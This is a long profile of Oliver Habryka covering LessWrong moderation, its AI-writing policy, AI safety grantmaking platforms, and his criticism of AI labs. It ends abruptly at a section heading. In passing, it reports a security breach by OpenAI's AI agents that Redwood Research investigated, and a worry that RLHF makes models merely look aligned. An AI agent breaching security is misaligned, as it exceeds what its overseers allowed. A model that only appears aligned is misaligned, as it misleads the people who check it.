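# Oliver Habryka on running LessWrong, AI safety funding and criticism of AI labs

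## Habryka's career and how he runs LessWrong

Oliver Habryka is the chief executive of Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a public forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the AI Alignment Forum, its companion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It also owns Lighthaven, a conference and residency campus. Habryka helps give out money for AI safety as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which is supported by donors and aims to reduce catastrophic risks. He is also a persistent public critic of the companies that train the most advanced AI models, of large funders, and of the movement where he started his career.

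That movement is effective altruism (EA), which tries to do the most good with money and careers and has supplied much of the funding for AI safety. It overlaps with the rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong and the Sequences, a long series of essays on clear thinking by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Habryka's opinions carry weight in both, partly because he runs places where their members argue and meet. He says ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, but he concedes that it is much harder to show that those ideas help readers make better decisions. He posts on the forum as habryka, and his profile there includes a "canary", a notice that he has not signed any contract whose existence he must keep secret. Removing the notice would suggest that he had signed one.

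### From EA Global to Lightcone

Habryka worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism while at university and organised EA Global, the effective altruism conference series. He had just left the Centre when he took on LessWrong in 2017. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum in 2009, had stepped back from moderating it. Activity was falling fast, and one aggrieved user was creating hundreds of fake accounts a day to downvote people he disliked. The site ran on an old copy of Reddit's code, which gave moderators almost no way to stop him, and at one point they switched off downvoting altogether. Matthew Graves, a long-standing user who then held final authority over the site, had no plans for it and let Habryka try running it. Habryka says he was not much of a programmer, and some of the code he wrote that year slowed the site for a long time.

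He thought earlier revivals had failed for lack of trust, because writers won't put work into a forum they expect to decay, and nobody wants to maintain one that writers are leaving. So he promised the core contributors that he would keep LessWrong healthy for five years. He suspects the redesign helped largely by showing that somebody was looking after the site. In 2018 the users voted to move to the new site instead of turning the old one into an archive.

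The AI Alignment Forum opened the same year on the same software. Before then, newcomers learned about AI alignment mostly by talking to a handful of researchers, or by spending 200 hours or more on scattered material. Lightcone estimates that by 2020 someone could get a working grasp of it by reading good posts for 20 to 30 hours.

The LessWrong team soon took on work beyond the forum and renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka's post *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* listed this work as grantmaking, events, support for other forums and office space for organisations in the Bay Area. LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021) dates the announcement to 1 October 2021. Around that time, Ruben Bloom, who posts as Ruby, took over the daily running of the forum while Habryka turned to in-person projects. Habryka remained head administrator and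 kept the final say over the forum.

### Lighthaven

In November 2022 Lightcone bought a hotel in downtown Berkeley with a loan from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety. The interest is about $1 million a year. Lightcone converted the hotel into a campus of about 30,000 square feet and opened it for bookings in September 2023. Outside organisations run almost all of the events there, and a few scholars and writers live on site.

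In 2024, Lightcone charged groups it already knew the midpoint between the most the organiser said it would pay before preferring its next-best venue and Lightcone's own estimate of the hosting cost. If an event was worth $40,000 to its organiser and cost $20,000 to host, the organiser would pay $30,000. On average, organisers put the value of their events at about twice the hosting cost. If anything, this probably understates what the venue is worth to them, since they could save money by naming a low figure.

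Lightcone directly runs one annual event, LessOnline, a festival for bloggers that began in 2024. More than 600 people came in 2025, and the 360 who filled in the feedback form gave it an average rating of 8.5.

### What the forum is for

Habryka gives two reasons for working on LessWrong. One is the risk that humanity goes extinct this century. The other is the skill of thinking well, which he believes makes discussion of that risk better there than elsewhere. He thinks a forum like this lets people change what others do by explaining their beliefs clearly. Someone writes down why a problem matters, strangers check the reasoning, and some of them change careers. He is less impressed with LessWrong as a way to teach thinking. It offers no exercises and little practice, and he has said that "on a cosmic scale, it sucks". He makes the more modest claim that most institutions push people towards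 worse thinking and LessWrong does so less.

In his 2017 strategy for the site, Habryka borrowed an argument from Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, who wanted one shared conversation instead of scattered blogs. In her view, arguments build on each other only if participants can assume that others have read the earlier ones, and if others point out when someone ignores a rebuttal.

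The design of the software follows from this. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total, called karma, determines how prominently the site shows them. Users with more karma cast heavier votes. Comments also have a separate agreement score, so readers can upvote a good argument while disagreeing with its conclusion. Every December, users begin a Review of the previous calendar year's posts, in which they write assessments and vote again. Even the newest of those posts is about a year old by then, so the excitement has usually faded and some predictions can be checked against what happened. The code is open source, and the EA Forum runs on a version of it.

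LessWrong has also run stranger experiments with incentives. Petrov Day marks a Soviet officer's refusal in 1983 to treat a false missile alarm as real. On that day, the site has given chosen users codes for a button that takes down its front page, and in 2020 one of them fell for a hoax message and pressed it. In April 2022, the site renamed karma "Good Heart Tokens" and paid users a dollar per token for a week.

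In 2025 LessWrong had about 4.2 million users and 22 million page views, with nearly twice as many users as the year before.

### The ban of Said Achmiz

The clearest example of Habryka's approach to moderation is his 2025 decision to ban Said Achmiz, one of the forum's best-known critics, for three years. Achmiz was a leading contributor to GreaterWrong, an alternative interface that many readers prefer. In *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads*, a ruling on an earlier quarrel, Raymond Arnold (2023) put Achmiz among the most complained-about users since the relaunch, but also wrote of good qualities he would be sad to lose. At the time of that ruling, Habryka had recently recommended a Long-Term Future Fund grant to Achmiz. He had also suggested paying him between $10,000 and $100,000 to comment differently or less.

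Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, describes two ways a forum can go bad. In the "LinkedIn attractor", members protect one another's reputations and nobody says anything critical. In the "sneer attractor", members tear things down with vague contempt and build nothing. Habryka grants that Achmiz helped guard LessWrong against the LinkedIn attractor, but banned him because he thought Achmiz was dragging the site towards the sneer attractor.

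The complaint concerns a pattern more than any single comment. Achmiz would ask an author for a definition or an example in a way that suggested negligence. The author would write a long answer, which Achmiz would dismiss as confused or insufficient. If anyone asked what standard he was applying, he would deny that he was passing judgement. Habryka guesses that an acceptable reply takes about five times as long to write as the criticism, so a persistent critic can exhaust almost any author, whatever the quality of the post. Authors couldn't easily ignore him either, because Achmiz held that readers should assume an author is ignorant if the author leaves a simple request for clarification unanswered. The moderators rejected that rule, but most people reading a thread had no way of knowing they had.

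Habryka also borrows from the economics of crime, where a penalty deters an offence only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it exceeds the offender's gain. If moderators catch one offence in five, the penalty must be more than five times the gain. Veiled aggression is harder to prove than open insult, so Habryka would punish it more heavily once he is sure of it. But its ambiguity also makes it easier to punish someone who meant no harm, and the formula doesn't account for that mistake.

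The moderators had tried milder measures first. They warned Achmiz repeatedly from about 2017 and in 2023 limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. They also encouraged authors to use a tool that lets them bar particular users from commenting on their posts. Achmiz responded that authors who used it deserved public censure, and when one barred him in 2025, he and others called the author a coward.

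The fullest defence of Achmiz came the next year in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), by a friend of his with more than a hundred posts on the site. It mainly argues that a forum can force people to improve their arguments only if commenters are free to point out whatever is wrong with them. The users who told Habryka that posting felt unrewarding complained that critics were pedantic and superior, not that they were mistaken. One of Habryka's examples involves an essay by Benjamin Hoffman, who had said that his explanation of yeast would enable a reader to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz pointed to cider-making instructions that warn of poor results from naive methods. Habryka lists this as an insinuation and never says whether Achmiz was right.

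The defence also accuses Habryka of going back on the purpose of the relaunch. In 2017 he wanted one place where the scattered community could talk, but in 2025 he told users who disliked his rule that there were many other places on the internet. The defence also argues that there was no need to ban Achmiz from the site, since authors could already bar him individually. Achmiz himself rejected the premise that he had failed to "learn" to comment well, replying that he and the moderators simply disagreed about what good commenting is.

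Achmiz's defenders judge each comment by whether it is relevant and true, while Habryka looks at who stops writing after years of such comments. The defenders have the stronger argument about the cider. Habryka's evidence that authors left is thin, because he reports conversations with users but doesn't count the departures. His argument about the milder remedy is stronger. Barring users post by post works only if authors can do it without a fight, and Achmiz had made it a fight. The ban also had drawbacks. One commenter under the announcement called it a "critical step backwards" and said this would be their last disagreement with the moderators.

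Habryka chose to decide the case alone. He had considered a panel of judges but rejected it because panel members rarely have a stake in the outcome and committees tend to choose what is easiest to defend. He prefers one named person whom users can argue with and who might change his mind on the spot. As safeguards, he promises to wait a few days before serious bans, to let colleagues publish their dissent, and in nearly all cases to let the banned user reply on the site. Anyone who wants him removed can try to persuade Yudkowsky to appoint another head moderator, or Lightcone's board to replace him as chief executive. He admits the exact procedure is less clear than he would like.

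Some critics say the software concentrates power in the same way. Weighted votes give established users more say over what everyone reads, and authors with enough karma can bar people who disagree with them from commenting on their posts. These critics think both features breed groupthink that independent blogs would avoid. Wei Dai, a long-standing member, argued against letting authors bar commenters in the weeks before the ban. Habryka answers that a forum needs people willing to put forward new ideas, and that it dies quietly when they conclude it isn't worth the trouble. The site's moderators supervise authors' use of the tool, and a user barred from one post can still write elsewhere on LessWrong, as Achmiz did.

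That is a fair answer about authors, but it barely addresses the votes. Habryka suspects that three replies deep in a thread about Achmiz, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a few very active users with high voting power, and that the scores then misled authors about what the site as a whole thought of them. He can't be sure, because he looks at voting records only to investigate abuse. If he is right, that supports the critics, because vote weighting made a small group's view look like a consensus. He has considered limits on voting, but he also sees taking away a user's votes as an advantage of a ban.

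### Writing by machines

By 2025, chatbots were recommending LessWrong to people who wanted to discuss AI, and many of those people arrived with an essay that a chatbot had written. Handling these submissions took much of the moderators' time. New content more than tripled that year. The team rebuilt its moderation screen, which cut the time per submission by roughly 40 percent, and began to rely on software that detects AI text.

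Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, measured the change with Pangram, the detector that LessWrong uses. In samples of 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users for each year, Pangram flagged 16 percent of the new users' posts in 2024 and 74 percent in 2026. For established users, the share rose from 3 percent to 6 percent. Ruby also ran the detector on 1,226 passages written before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to fool it, and it flagged none of them. False alarms therefore look rare, at least for prose written before chatbots. This test could not measure how much AI text the detector misses.

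The first rules, in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), allowed established users to write with the help of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, if they added significant value and vouched for every claim. As a rough guideline, they were to spend at least one minute of work per 50 words. First-time writers could not use any AI text. Under an odd exception that still stands, an AI agent may post without a human collaborator if it has information that is not widely known and believes, after careful consideration, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

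The 2025 rules also forbade the typical style of an AI assistant, which in practice ruled out most AI text. Moderators enforced this fairly consistently on newcomers but very unevenly on regulars. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) replaced this rule with a clearer one. Authors must now put text that an LLM wrote or substantially revised inside a marked block that names the model. Light editing and research help need no label. Software rejects posts with too much unmarked AI text, including those by established users. The rationale is that writing is a form of testimony. A reader who asks an author "why are you so sure of this?" expects the author to hold the belief, but if a model wrote the sentence, the author may realize on rereading that he isn't sure at all.

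Neel Nanda, an AI researcher with several widely read posts on the site, objected that a label would lead readers to skip work he fully stands behind. He dictates his drafts, has a model tidy them in his own style and then edits the result. The moderators answered that tidying a transcript counts as light editing, and that the detector had scored his posts at zero. They rejected his suggestion that authors simply declare that they stand by the text, because even experienced users had too often been wrong about whether they did. One moderator wanted to go further by making AI passages look like quotations, so that people skimming wouldn't mistake them for the author's own words. The rule is easy to justify as a response to the flood of newcomers, but for careful writers who work closely with a model, a good deal still depends on a moderator's sense of what reads like AI.

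### Inkhaven

Discussion of AI also threatens to crowd out other subjects on LessWrong. Habryka wants much of this discussion because he thinks helping people understand AI is the most useful thing Lightcone can do. But he values LessWrong for a habit of reasoning that came out of essays on many topics, and a front page devoted to AI would lose some of that. Late in 2025 he quoted a reader who said the front page had begun to feel "corporate", full of posts pitched at the lowest common denominator. The reader credited a new programme with making it livelier and more varied.

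Inkhaven was a residency at Lighthaven in November 2025. Its 41 writers paid to attend and had to publish a blog post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and these averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for the rest. They also wrote 11 of the top 20 posts, so an Inkhaven post was about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20. By these measures, the daily deadlines did not lower the standard of writing.

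Karma measures how much voters liked a post, with regulars' votes counting for more. It also rises with the popularity of the topic and the author, and it is weak evidence of whether the argument is correct or the range of subjects has widened. The comparison is also limited because the residents were good enough writers to seek out such a programme, and they were living among people likely to read and vote on their work. Without knowing how much karma the same writers earned before they came, nobody can separate the effect of the residency from the effect of choosing them. The Review will be a harder test, and posts from November 2025 first become eligible in the round that begins in December 2026.

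A second Inkhaven residency ran in April 2026. Soon afterwards, readers argued about whether LessWrong's front page had become dull. One explanation was chance, and another was that Inkhaven had just ended, which would mean the residency improves the front page only while it is running. A third residency seems to have run in November, when Lorxus again did an unofficial version from outside, with posts on floral cocktails and what everyone knows about cooking (Lorxus, 2026, *Lorxus Does Budget Inkhaven For a Third Time*).

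## How he thinks AI safety money should be given away

Habryka wants many people to decide how AI safety money is given away, each showing their reasons, although he wants one named person to decide whom to ban from LessWrong. He considers the problem of a rich donor who wants to do good and has almost nobody to trust. Applicants oversell themselves, many of the best grants are small, and outsiders can rarely tell how much more money an organisation could use. In *Lightcone Commons*, the post that launched his own funding platform, Habryka (2026) observes that many donors let relatives or old friends choose the grants. Others set up foundations, whose aims often drift from the donor's and which seldom attract the best evaluators. He would rather pay several independent judges, let them argue where the donor can watch, and leave the donor to choose whom to follow.

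### The 2019 writeups

His practice of publishing his reasons goes back to the Long-Term Future Fund. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019), it paid $875,150 to 21 grantees in that round. After applications closed, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, so the managers reopened applications for two weeks. They then voted independently and discussed the grants until they reached a consensus. Habryka posted the results on the EA Forum and answered questions there.

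Some of the entries in that thread are brief. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave Lucius Caviola $50,000 for a two-year postdoc at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism, and explained in a few lines that an academic the managers trusted thought well of him and that another fund would share the cost. Habryka's own entries are much longer. In one of the most disputed, he recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's book-length fan fiction about clear thinking, to winners of two mathematical olympiads. He divided the case into three questions: how reading the book affects people, whether olympiad winners are a good group to give it to, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

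Readers objected that the book is free online, and that fan fiction seemed a strange purchase for a fund meant to prevent catastrophes. They could at least use the writeup to say which of the three steps they rejected, which a one-line announcement would not have allowed. But the writeup couldn't settle the first step, because the people best placed to say what the book did for them are the people it worked on. Habryka faces the same difficulty when he argues for the value of LessWrong.

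### How the S-Process works

The fund's managers had to agree. The S-Process, which Habryka's team developed with the researcher Andrew Critch and others for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), doesn't require its evaluators to agree. After charities apply, each evaluator draws a curve for each charity showing how much good the next dollar would do there. The curves usually fall, because a charity's tenth $10,000 tends to do less good than its first. Software then spends an imaginary budget for each evaluator, always giving the next dollar to the charity whose curve is highest for that evaluator.

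The evaluators next meet to discuss their differences. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's description of its 2023 round, they choose topics by approval voting, with each person free to vote for as many as they like, and can revise their curves until the last meeting ends. The funders also draw curves, but for evaluators instead of charities. A funder might trust one evaluator with the first $1 million and then prefer to split the rest between two. The software combines both sets of curves and shows the grants that would result.

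In a hypothetical example, a funder has $150,000 to give and two evaluators, Ana and Ben. Ana would bring a research group up to $90,000, then put the rest into a training course. Ben would give a newsletter $20,000, bring the research group up to $90,000, then give the rest to the newsletter. When both want to fund the same charity, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets.

| Charity | Ana has $100,000, Ben $50,000 | Ana has $50,000, Ben $100,000 |
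|---|---|---|
| Research group | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Training course | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Newsletter | $20,000 | $40,000 |

If Ana has the larger budget, she pays $60,000 of the research group's $90,000 and Ben pays $30,000. Ana's remaining $40,000 goes to the course and Ben's remaining $20,000 to the newsletter. If the funder reverses the budgets, the research group still gets $90,000, because both evaluators want it to. Choosing which of them gets the larger budget therefore affects only $20,000 of the $150,000.

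The funder could not have known that in advance, which is the main reason for letting the funder decide last. A donor who hands over a budget at the start is relying on an evaluator's reputation. Here the donor can read the arguments, look at the simulated grants, try a different division and decline to give if none of them appeals. This order also means the evaluators don't know how much money they will direct, so they have to rank far more grants than they expect to fund, and they have a reason to explain themselves.

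The method is weak when several funders like the same charity. Unlike an investor, who wants to get in early, a donor does best by waiting for others to pay. Splitting the bill removes that temptation only if funders report their preferences honestly, because a funder can still leave a popular charity off their list and let the others pay for it. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that participants can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI and has been an SFF evaluator four times. His confidence is reasonable for a small group whose members expect to meet again, but less clearly so for dozens of newly rich strangers.

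### From SFF to Lightcone Commons

In 2023 Lightcone ran a faster version called Lightspeed Grants, with Tallinn as the main funder. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* asked applicants for only one or two hours of work and offered video calls to anyone likely to procrastinate. About five evaluators judged the applications, and Lightcone aimed to decide within 60 days. The evaluators recommended $9.62 million in grants, which SFF included in the $21.29 million it announced for its own round.

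By 2026 Habryka wanted to change SFF's rules as well as its speed. SFF normally expects an applicant to win a "speculation grant", a quick grant that an individual makes from a personal budget, before the main round considers the applicant on equal terms. Habryka thinks SFF should drop this filter, along with compulsory meetings, special tracks for particular subjects, and the requirement that every evaluator look at every application. He also dislikes the special treatment of matching pledges, where a funder promises money if others give too, and would have evaluators weigh a pledge like any other evidence.

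People familiar with SFF corrected him on two points in the comments on his launch post. Evaluators can admit an application that has no speculation grant if they evaluate it themselves. The AI "rubric" he had criticised appeared to be a checklist that suggested improvements to evaluators' notes, and nobody had to follow it. Habryka softened his wording about speculation grants as a filter and removed a remark about the rubric, but he said he still wouldn't tell an applicant that a speculation grant was optional "in any meaningful way".

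His complaint about workload has better support. SFF asks evaluators for about 30 hours of work, and Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times that. In the 2026 round, he had more than 200 applications to review even after the filter, and he thought the process "was clearly breaking down". He still judged it worthwhile overall, and would have been glad for his choices to receive far more money than the round had to give.

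Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026. Habryka expected its first round to distribute about $20 million, with further rounds every three months. Evaluators may stick to subjects they know, and nobody can veto a grant that somebody else wants to make. For urgent cases, a funder can give a trusted person a budget to spend immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the project also wins funding in the next round, the first $10,000 of the new award refills the budget. This lets the trusted person fund a project before the next round without anyone paying for it twice.

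One reader complained that applicants could wait up to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that the fixed deadline applied only to the first round, that later decisions would average about two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had settled its first set of grants. It had also begun to take applications through a partner, the Epistemics Fund. Each application to that fund also enters the general round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. The fund's sponsor is Ought, a nonprofit that received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019.

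The platform spreads judgement more widely than money or control. The pledges Habryka listed at launch total about $24 million. Tallinn pledged $10 million of that, on condition that others put in as much, and Dustin Moskovitz pledged about $5 million, so two men account for roughly three fifths. Funders may bring their own evaluators, but Habryka personally selects the rest. The first group included Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Habryka himself, who mostly know one another and already agree that AI may be catastrophic. Their mistakes are therefore probably correlated, even though nobody tells them what to write.

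Lightcone's staff also rate every application from one to five stars and attach a Pangram score before the evaluators see it. A commenter asked whether those ratings would influence where the money goes. They probably will to some extent, since Habryka hopes for thousands of applications and an evaluator with 40 or 50 hours cannot read them all.

Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money funders give through them, so an evaluator who allocates $2 million earns $40,000. That should attract better people than unpaid work would. But it also pressures evaluators to persuade donors, and they are paid long before anyone knows whether the grants did any good.

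Lightcone Commons has no veto over grants. It requires basic checks against fraud and can refuse to process a payment, but the funder can still send the money directly. Habryka intended this, since he built the platform for people who disagree strongly about what is harmful. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026), Nathan Young suspects that the field has returned to the "freewheeling" habits of 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, gave many individuals budgets to grant as they saw fit. Young wants a way to report bad behaviour that takes account of its wider effects, but he doesn't know how to build one without frightening people into silence. In reply, Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, suggested an "AI safety court" to hear allegations.

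### The dispute with Good Ventures

He has less patience with reputation as a reason to withhold a grant. Lightcone Commons complains that funders police the associations of the people they support because they care more about good publicity than about results. Its main target appears to be Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of the money it directs belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Habryka objects partly to the size of its share of the field's funding. When most organisations in a field hope for the same donor's money, they all have a reason to avoid whatever embarrasses that donor, even if they never receive a grant.

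In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several areas, including the rationalist community and work on whether AI systems might have moral standing. Habryka argued with Moskovitz about the decision on the EA Forum that year and discussed it again in a May 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He thought the decision showed the problem with a foundation whose expert staff can recommend only what one couple is willing to be seen supporting. The staff may be unable to fund a project even if they conclude it is excellent.

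Moskovitz did not accept that he was simply protecting his image. He said he had never expected to live up to Habryka's values and was trying to get back to living by his own. Each grant takes his attention and energy as well as his money, and he has to answer for work he may not believe in. On this view, a donor who funds things he cannot honestly defend has stopped making his own decisions, which is neither brave nor open-minded.

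That is a good answer to the charge of cowardice, and it would be odd to insist that Moskovitz keep funding a movement he no longer wants to be associated with. But it doesn't solve the problem of concentrated funding. If he has every right to leave, the organisations that depend on him are in more danger, and the case for finding other donors is stronger.

Large funders have advantages that Habryka's account tends to leave out. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is more than Habryka expected to distribute in his entire first round. A foundation with permanent staff can also support an organisation for years, which offers more security than funding from a panel that re-ranks its favourites every quarter.

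Despite this history, Moskovitz is among the first funders of Lightcone Commons. Habryka said Moskovitz might give $10 million over the first year if the opening round went well. The arrangement suits both men's arguments, because Moskovitz can restrict his share to work he is willing to stand behind but cannot stop Tallinn or anyone else from funding the rest.

### Lightcone as the test case

Habryka's main example of a good project going unfunded is his own organisation, Lightcone. He says every institution that used to fund it still considers it highly cost-effective, but several have cut or ended their support because of political or institutional constraints. Lightcone therefore depends on private donations. Going into 2026, he expected it to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million and thought it could continue much as before with $2 million.

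Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had worked on several of its grants to Lightcone, wrote in 2024 that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had done a great deal to bring people and knowledge into AI safety. He said supporting them was probably a good use of donations for readers who shared that goal. He also said that Good Ventures had left the area before Open Philanthropy decided whether to renew Lightcone's funding, and that he wasn't sure what the decision would have been. So Habryka is right that the withdrawal was not a judgment of Lightcone's work, but Rose's account doesn't show that a donor with fewer restrictions would have kept funding it. Rose's praise was also for the forums, so Lighthaven has to be judged separately.

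The broader evidence comes from surveys in 2020 and 2023, in which Open Philanthropy asked people doing promising work on long-term risks what had drawn them in or helped them along. LessWrong did well both times. This is better evidence than whether the forum's users like it, because the respondents had gone on to do useful work. But Open Philanthropy chose them partly through networks in which LessWrong is well known. Nobody surveyed the people who found the forum off-putting and went into another field, or those who would have reached AI safety anyway by a different route. The surveys make it likely that LessWrong mattered to many people now working on the problem, but they don't show how many more people an additional $1 million would bring in today.

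The same caution applies to Habryka's claim that nearly everyone who has thought seriously about existential risk and evaluated Lightcone as a donation rates it highly, because people who doubt an organisation rarely spend days evaluating it. Lightcone has raised $238,000 on Manifund, including $135,000 from four regrantors, individuals who give away budgets that others provide. This is modest evidence in Lightcone's favour, since the regrantors could have funded other projects.

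A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked why an organisation that seems to be in danger of bankruptcy every winter should coordinate everyone else's giving, and suggested that it might simply be bad at philanthropy. Habryka could answer that Lightcone's troubles are an example of the failure he is trying to fix, and Rose's account gives that answer some support. Lightcone did get through the year, and launched a new funding platform midway through it.

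The platform is also a source of income for Lightcone. It charges funders 3 percent on top of their grants, or $600,000 on a $20 million round. Four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million before costs and discounts for large donors, more than the $2 million Lightcone wanted from donations for 2026. Habryka is a grantee who believes funders have treated organisations like his badly. He designed the alternative, works on it as a paid evaluator, and heads the company that collects the fee. He also helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which pledged about $2 million to the first round. The rules don't restrict what evaluators can recommend, so one could presumably recommend Lightcone itself.

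None of this is hidden, and the visible rankings help funders notice favouritism. The fee also gives Habryka a good reason to keep donors happy, which is a useful check on him because he likes telling them they are wrong. But he now has a financial interest in his view that money should move through open platforms instead of foundations, which is a reason to discount it a little.

### The money from the AI labs

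The plan depends on new donors. In December 2025 Habryka predicted that Anthropic would go public and that its employees would then give away very large sums. Anthropic went public within a year. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) noted the listing on 19 November, and a week later Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) included it among the changes since October.

The surge of donations is harder to check so soon, because employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares, and many will take longer to decide what to support. In September Stan linked an expected further $40 billion a year in giving to two AI listings. Mowshowitz expects the new donors to be busy people with no experience of charity, who will fear that every friendship will turn into a pitch once they start giving. He thinks that by default they will choose safe,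 familiar names or give nothing for years. If he is right, they are the donors Habryka designed the platform for, although much of their wealth will come from a company whose conduct Habryka attacks.

Evaluators may run short before donors do. Mowshowitz used to publish a long annual guide to nonprofits, but in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) he said he had not had time to update it this season and instead offered an outlook centred on Lightcone Commons. The post also included an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa Research, a policy group he helps raise money for, so Habryka is not the only evaluator on the platform who is also looking for donors.

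More judges would still leave the field exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies. Chen asked how likely the leading labs are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied up in AI, in which case old and new donors would lose money at the same time. Another commenter wondered whether that would matter so much, because money for AI safety would also be worth less if AI stalled.

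## His case against the AI labs and his views on AI risk

Habryka's criticism of the companies behind that money began partly with doubts about his own work. In August 2021 Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and rationality. It cost roughly $1.4 million a year, including staff time and monthly bills of $70,000 for rent, about $35,000 for food and drink and about $5,000 for contractors. Between 500 and 600 people used the office, counting guests and parties. Lightcone closed it in March 2023, and *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reproduces the messages in which Habryka and his Lightcone colleague Ben Pace explained the decision to their tenants.

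One tenant, who spent a summer in the office on a training programme, estimated that they learned more than three times as fast around alignment researchers. Habryka closed the office because he no longer trusted the network it was helping to grow.

### How safety work might speed up the danger

Habryka thinks that people who worried about AI, and the ideas they spread, played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that some of their safety research then made AI easier to sell. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to make models do what people want. Habryka guesses that it also removed an obstacle to commercial products, attracted a lot of investment and perhaps started a race between Microsoft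 and Google. He also worried that RLHF makes a model look aligned before it is, so that people stop taking the problem seriously. If he is right, an office that makes everyone in this network more productive hastens the danger as well as the research meant to prevent it.

Pace compared Lightcone to the recruitment department of a large company. The department may be pleasant and well run, but if the company's product is harmful, the recruiters contribute to the harm. The comparison was close to literal, because one of the two wrote in the comments that much of what the offices did was lead people to jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

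Habryka thought there was only about a 3 percent chance that people close to the rationalist community had brought AI forward by more than a decade, because by then computing would have become cheap enough for somebody else to try the same methods. Another commenter guessed five years. Nobody offered a calculation, though the argument depends heavily on the size of the effect. In January of that year, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, had argued that the method had little effect on the pace of AI because companies could have made their models useful in other ways. He also thought researchers needed to get past the simple alignment problems before they could work productively on the hard ones.

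A reader who had become more optimistic about alignment objected that the offices had probably done good. Another commenter said the disagreement depended on how hard alignment is. Training many more researchers is worth some acceleration if trial and error on real models can solve alignment, but otherwise the extra researchers achieve little and the acceleration still leaves less time. Habryka was pessimistic about the research, so he saw the same facts about the offices less favorably.

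He was also suspicious of his own reasons. In a message first written in October 2022, he noted that people often feel alienated when their surroundings become more professional and invent elaborate justifications for preferring the old ways, and he thought some of that applied to him. The closure may not have changed much. According to one reader, the organisations in the office raised money for a new one within weeks, from the same pool of funders.

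Early in 2025 another reader asked why the objection didn't also apply to Lighthaven, which seemed to be a grander version of the same thing. Pace answered that Lightcone had come to regret which community it invested in and how, but had never concluded that physical spaces were unimportant. An office commits its owner to supporting a fixed set of people for years, whereas a venue can host many different groups and turn to others when one disappoints. This answers the worry about commitment better than the worry about acceleration, because introducing a talented student to a lab has much the same effect whether the student rents a desk or comes for a weekend conference.

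### Research for show

Habryka also believed that much alignment research had the wrong aim. He estimated that about 70 percent of the field's money and full-time staff went into making alignment look legitimate, and the rest into solving it. He saw some value in the first aim and liked some of the results, but he thought that when most of a field works on its image, people stop asking whether the research is true or useful. A commenter who went through the field organisation by organisation estimated 10 to 20 percent instead of 70.

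Habryka put all of DeepMind's safety work in the first group. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher there, replied that such work took about 10 percent of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams. It had taken about 20 percent during a project on goal misgeneralisation, where an AI learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its designers intended. Shah defended the work as worth doing. Habryka was surprised because he had based his view on conversations with Shah. He remembered Shah saying that nearly everyone he worked with was trying to convince colleagues that the problem was real.

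Shah suggested that he had been talking about his collaborators on that one project, and Habryka accepted this as the most likely explanation. Habryka's best evidence about DeepMind was therefore probably a misunderstanding. This didn't explain the whole gap, because Shah was counting effort and Habryka was asking about motives. When asked about those, Shah guessed between 10 and 50 percent. The wider estimate of 70 percent also depends on who is counted. Habryka included academics and many people who had received Long-Term Future Fund grants to take PhDs, while the commenter seems to have had a smaller group in mind.

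### Anthropic's plan and its promises

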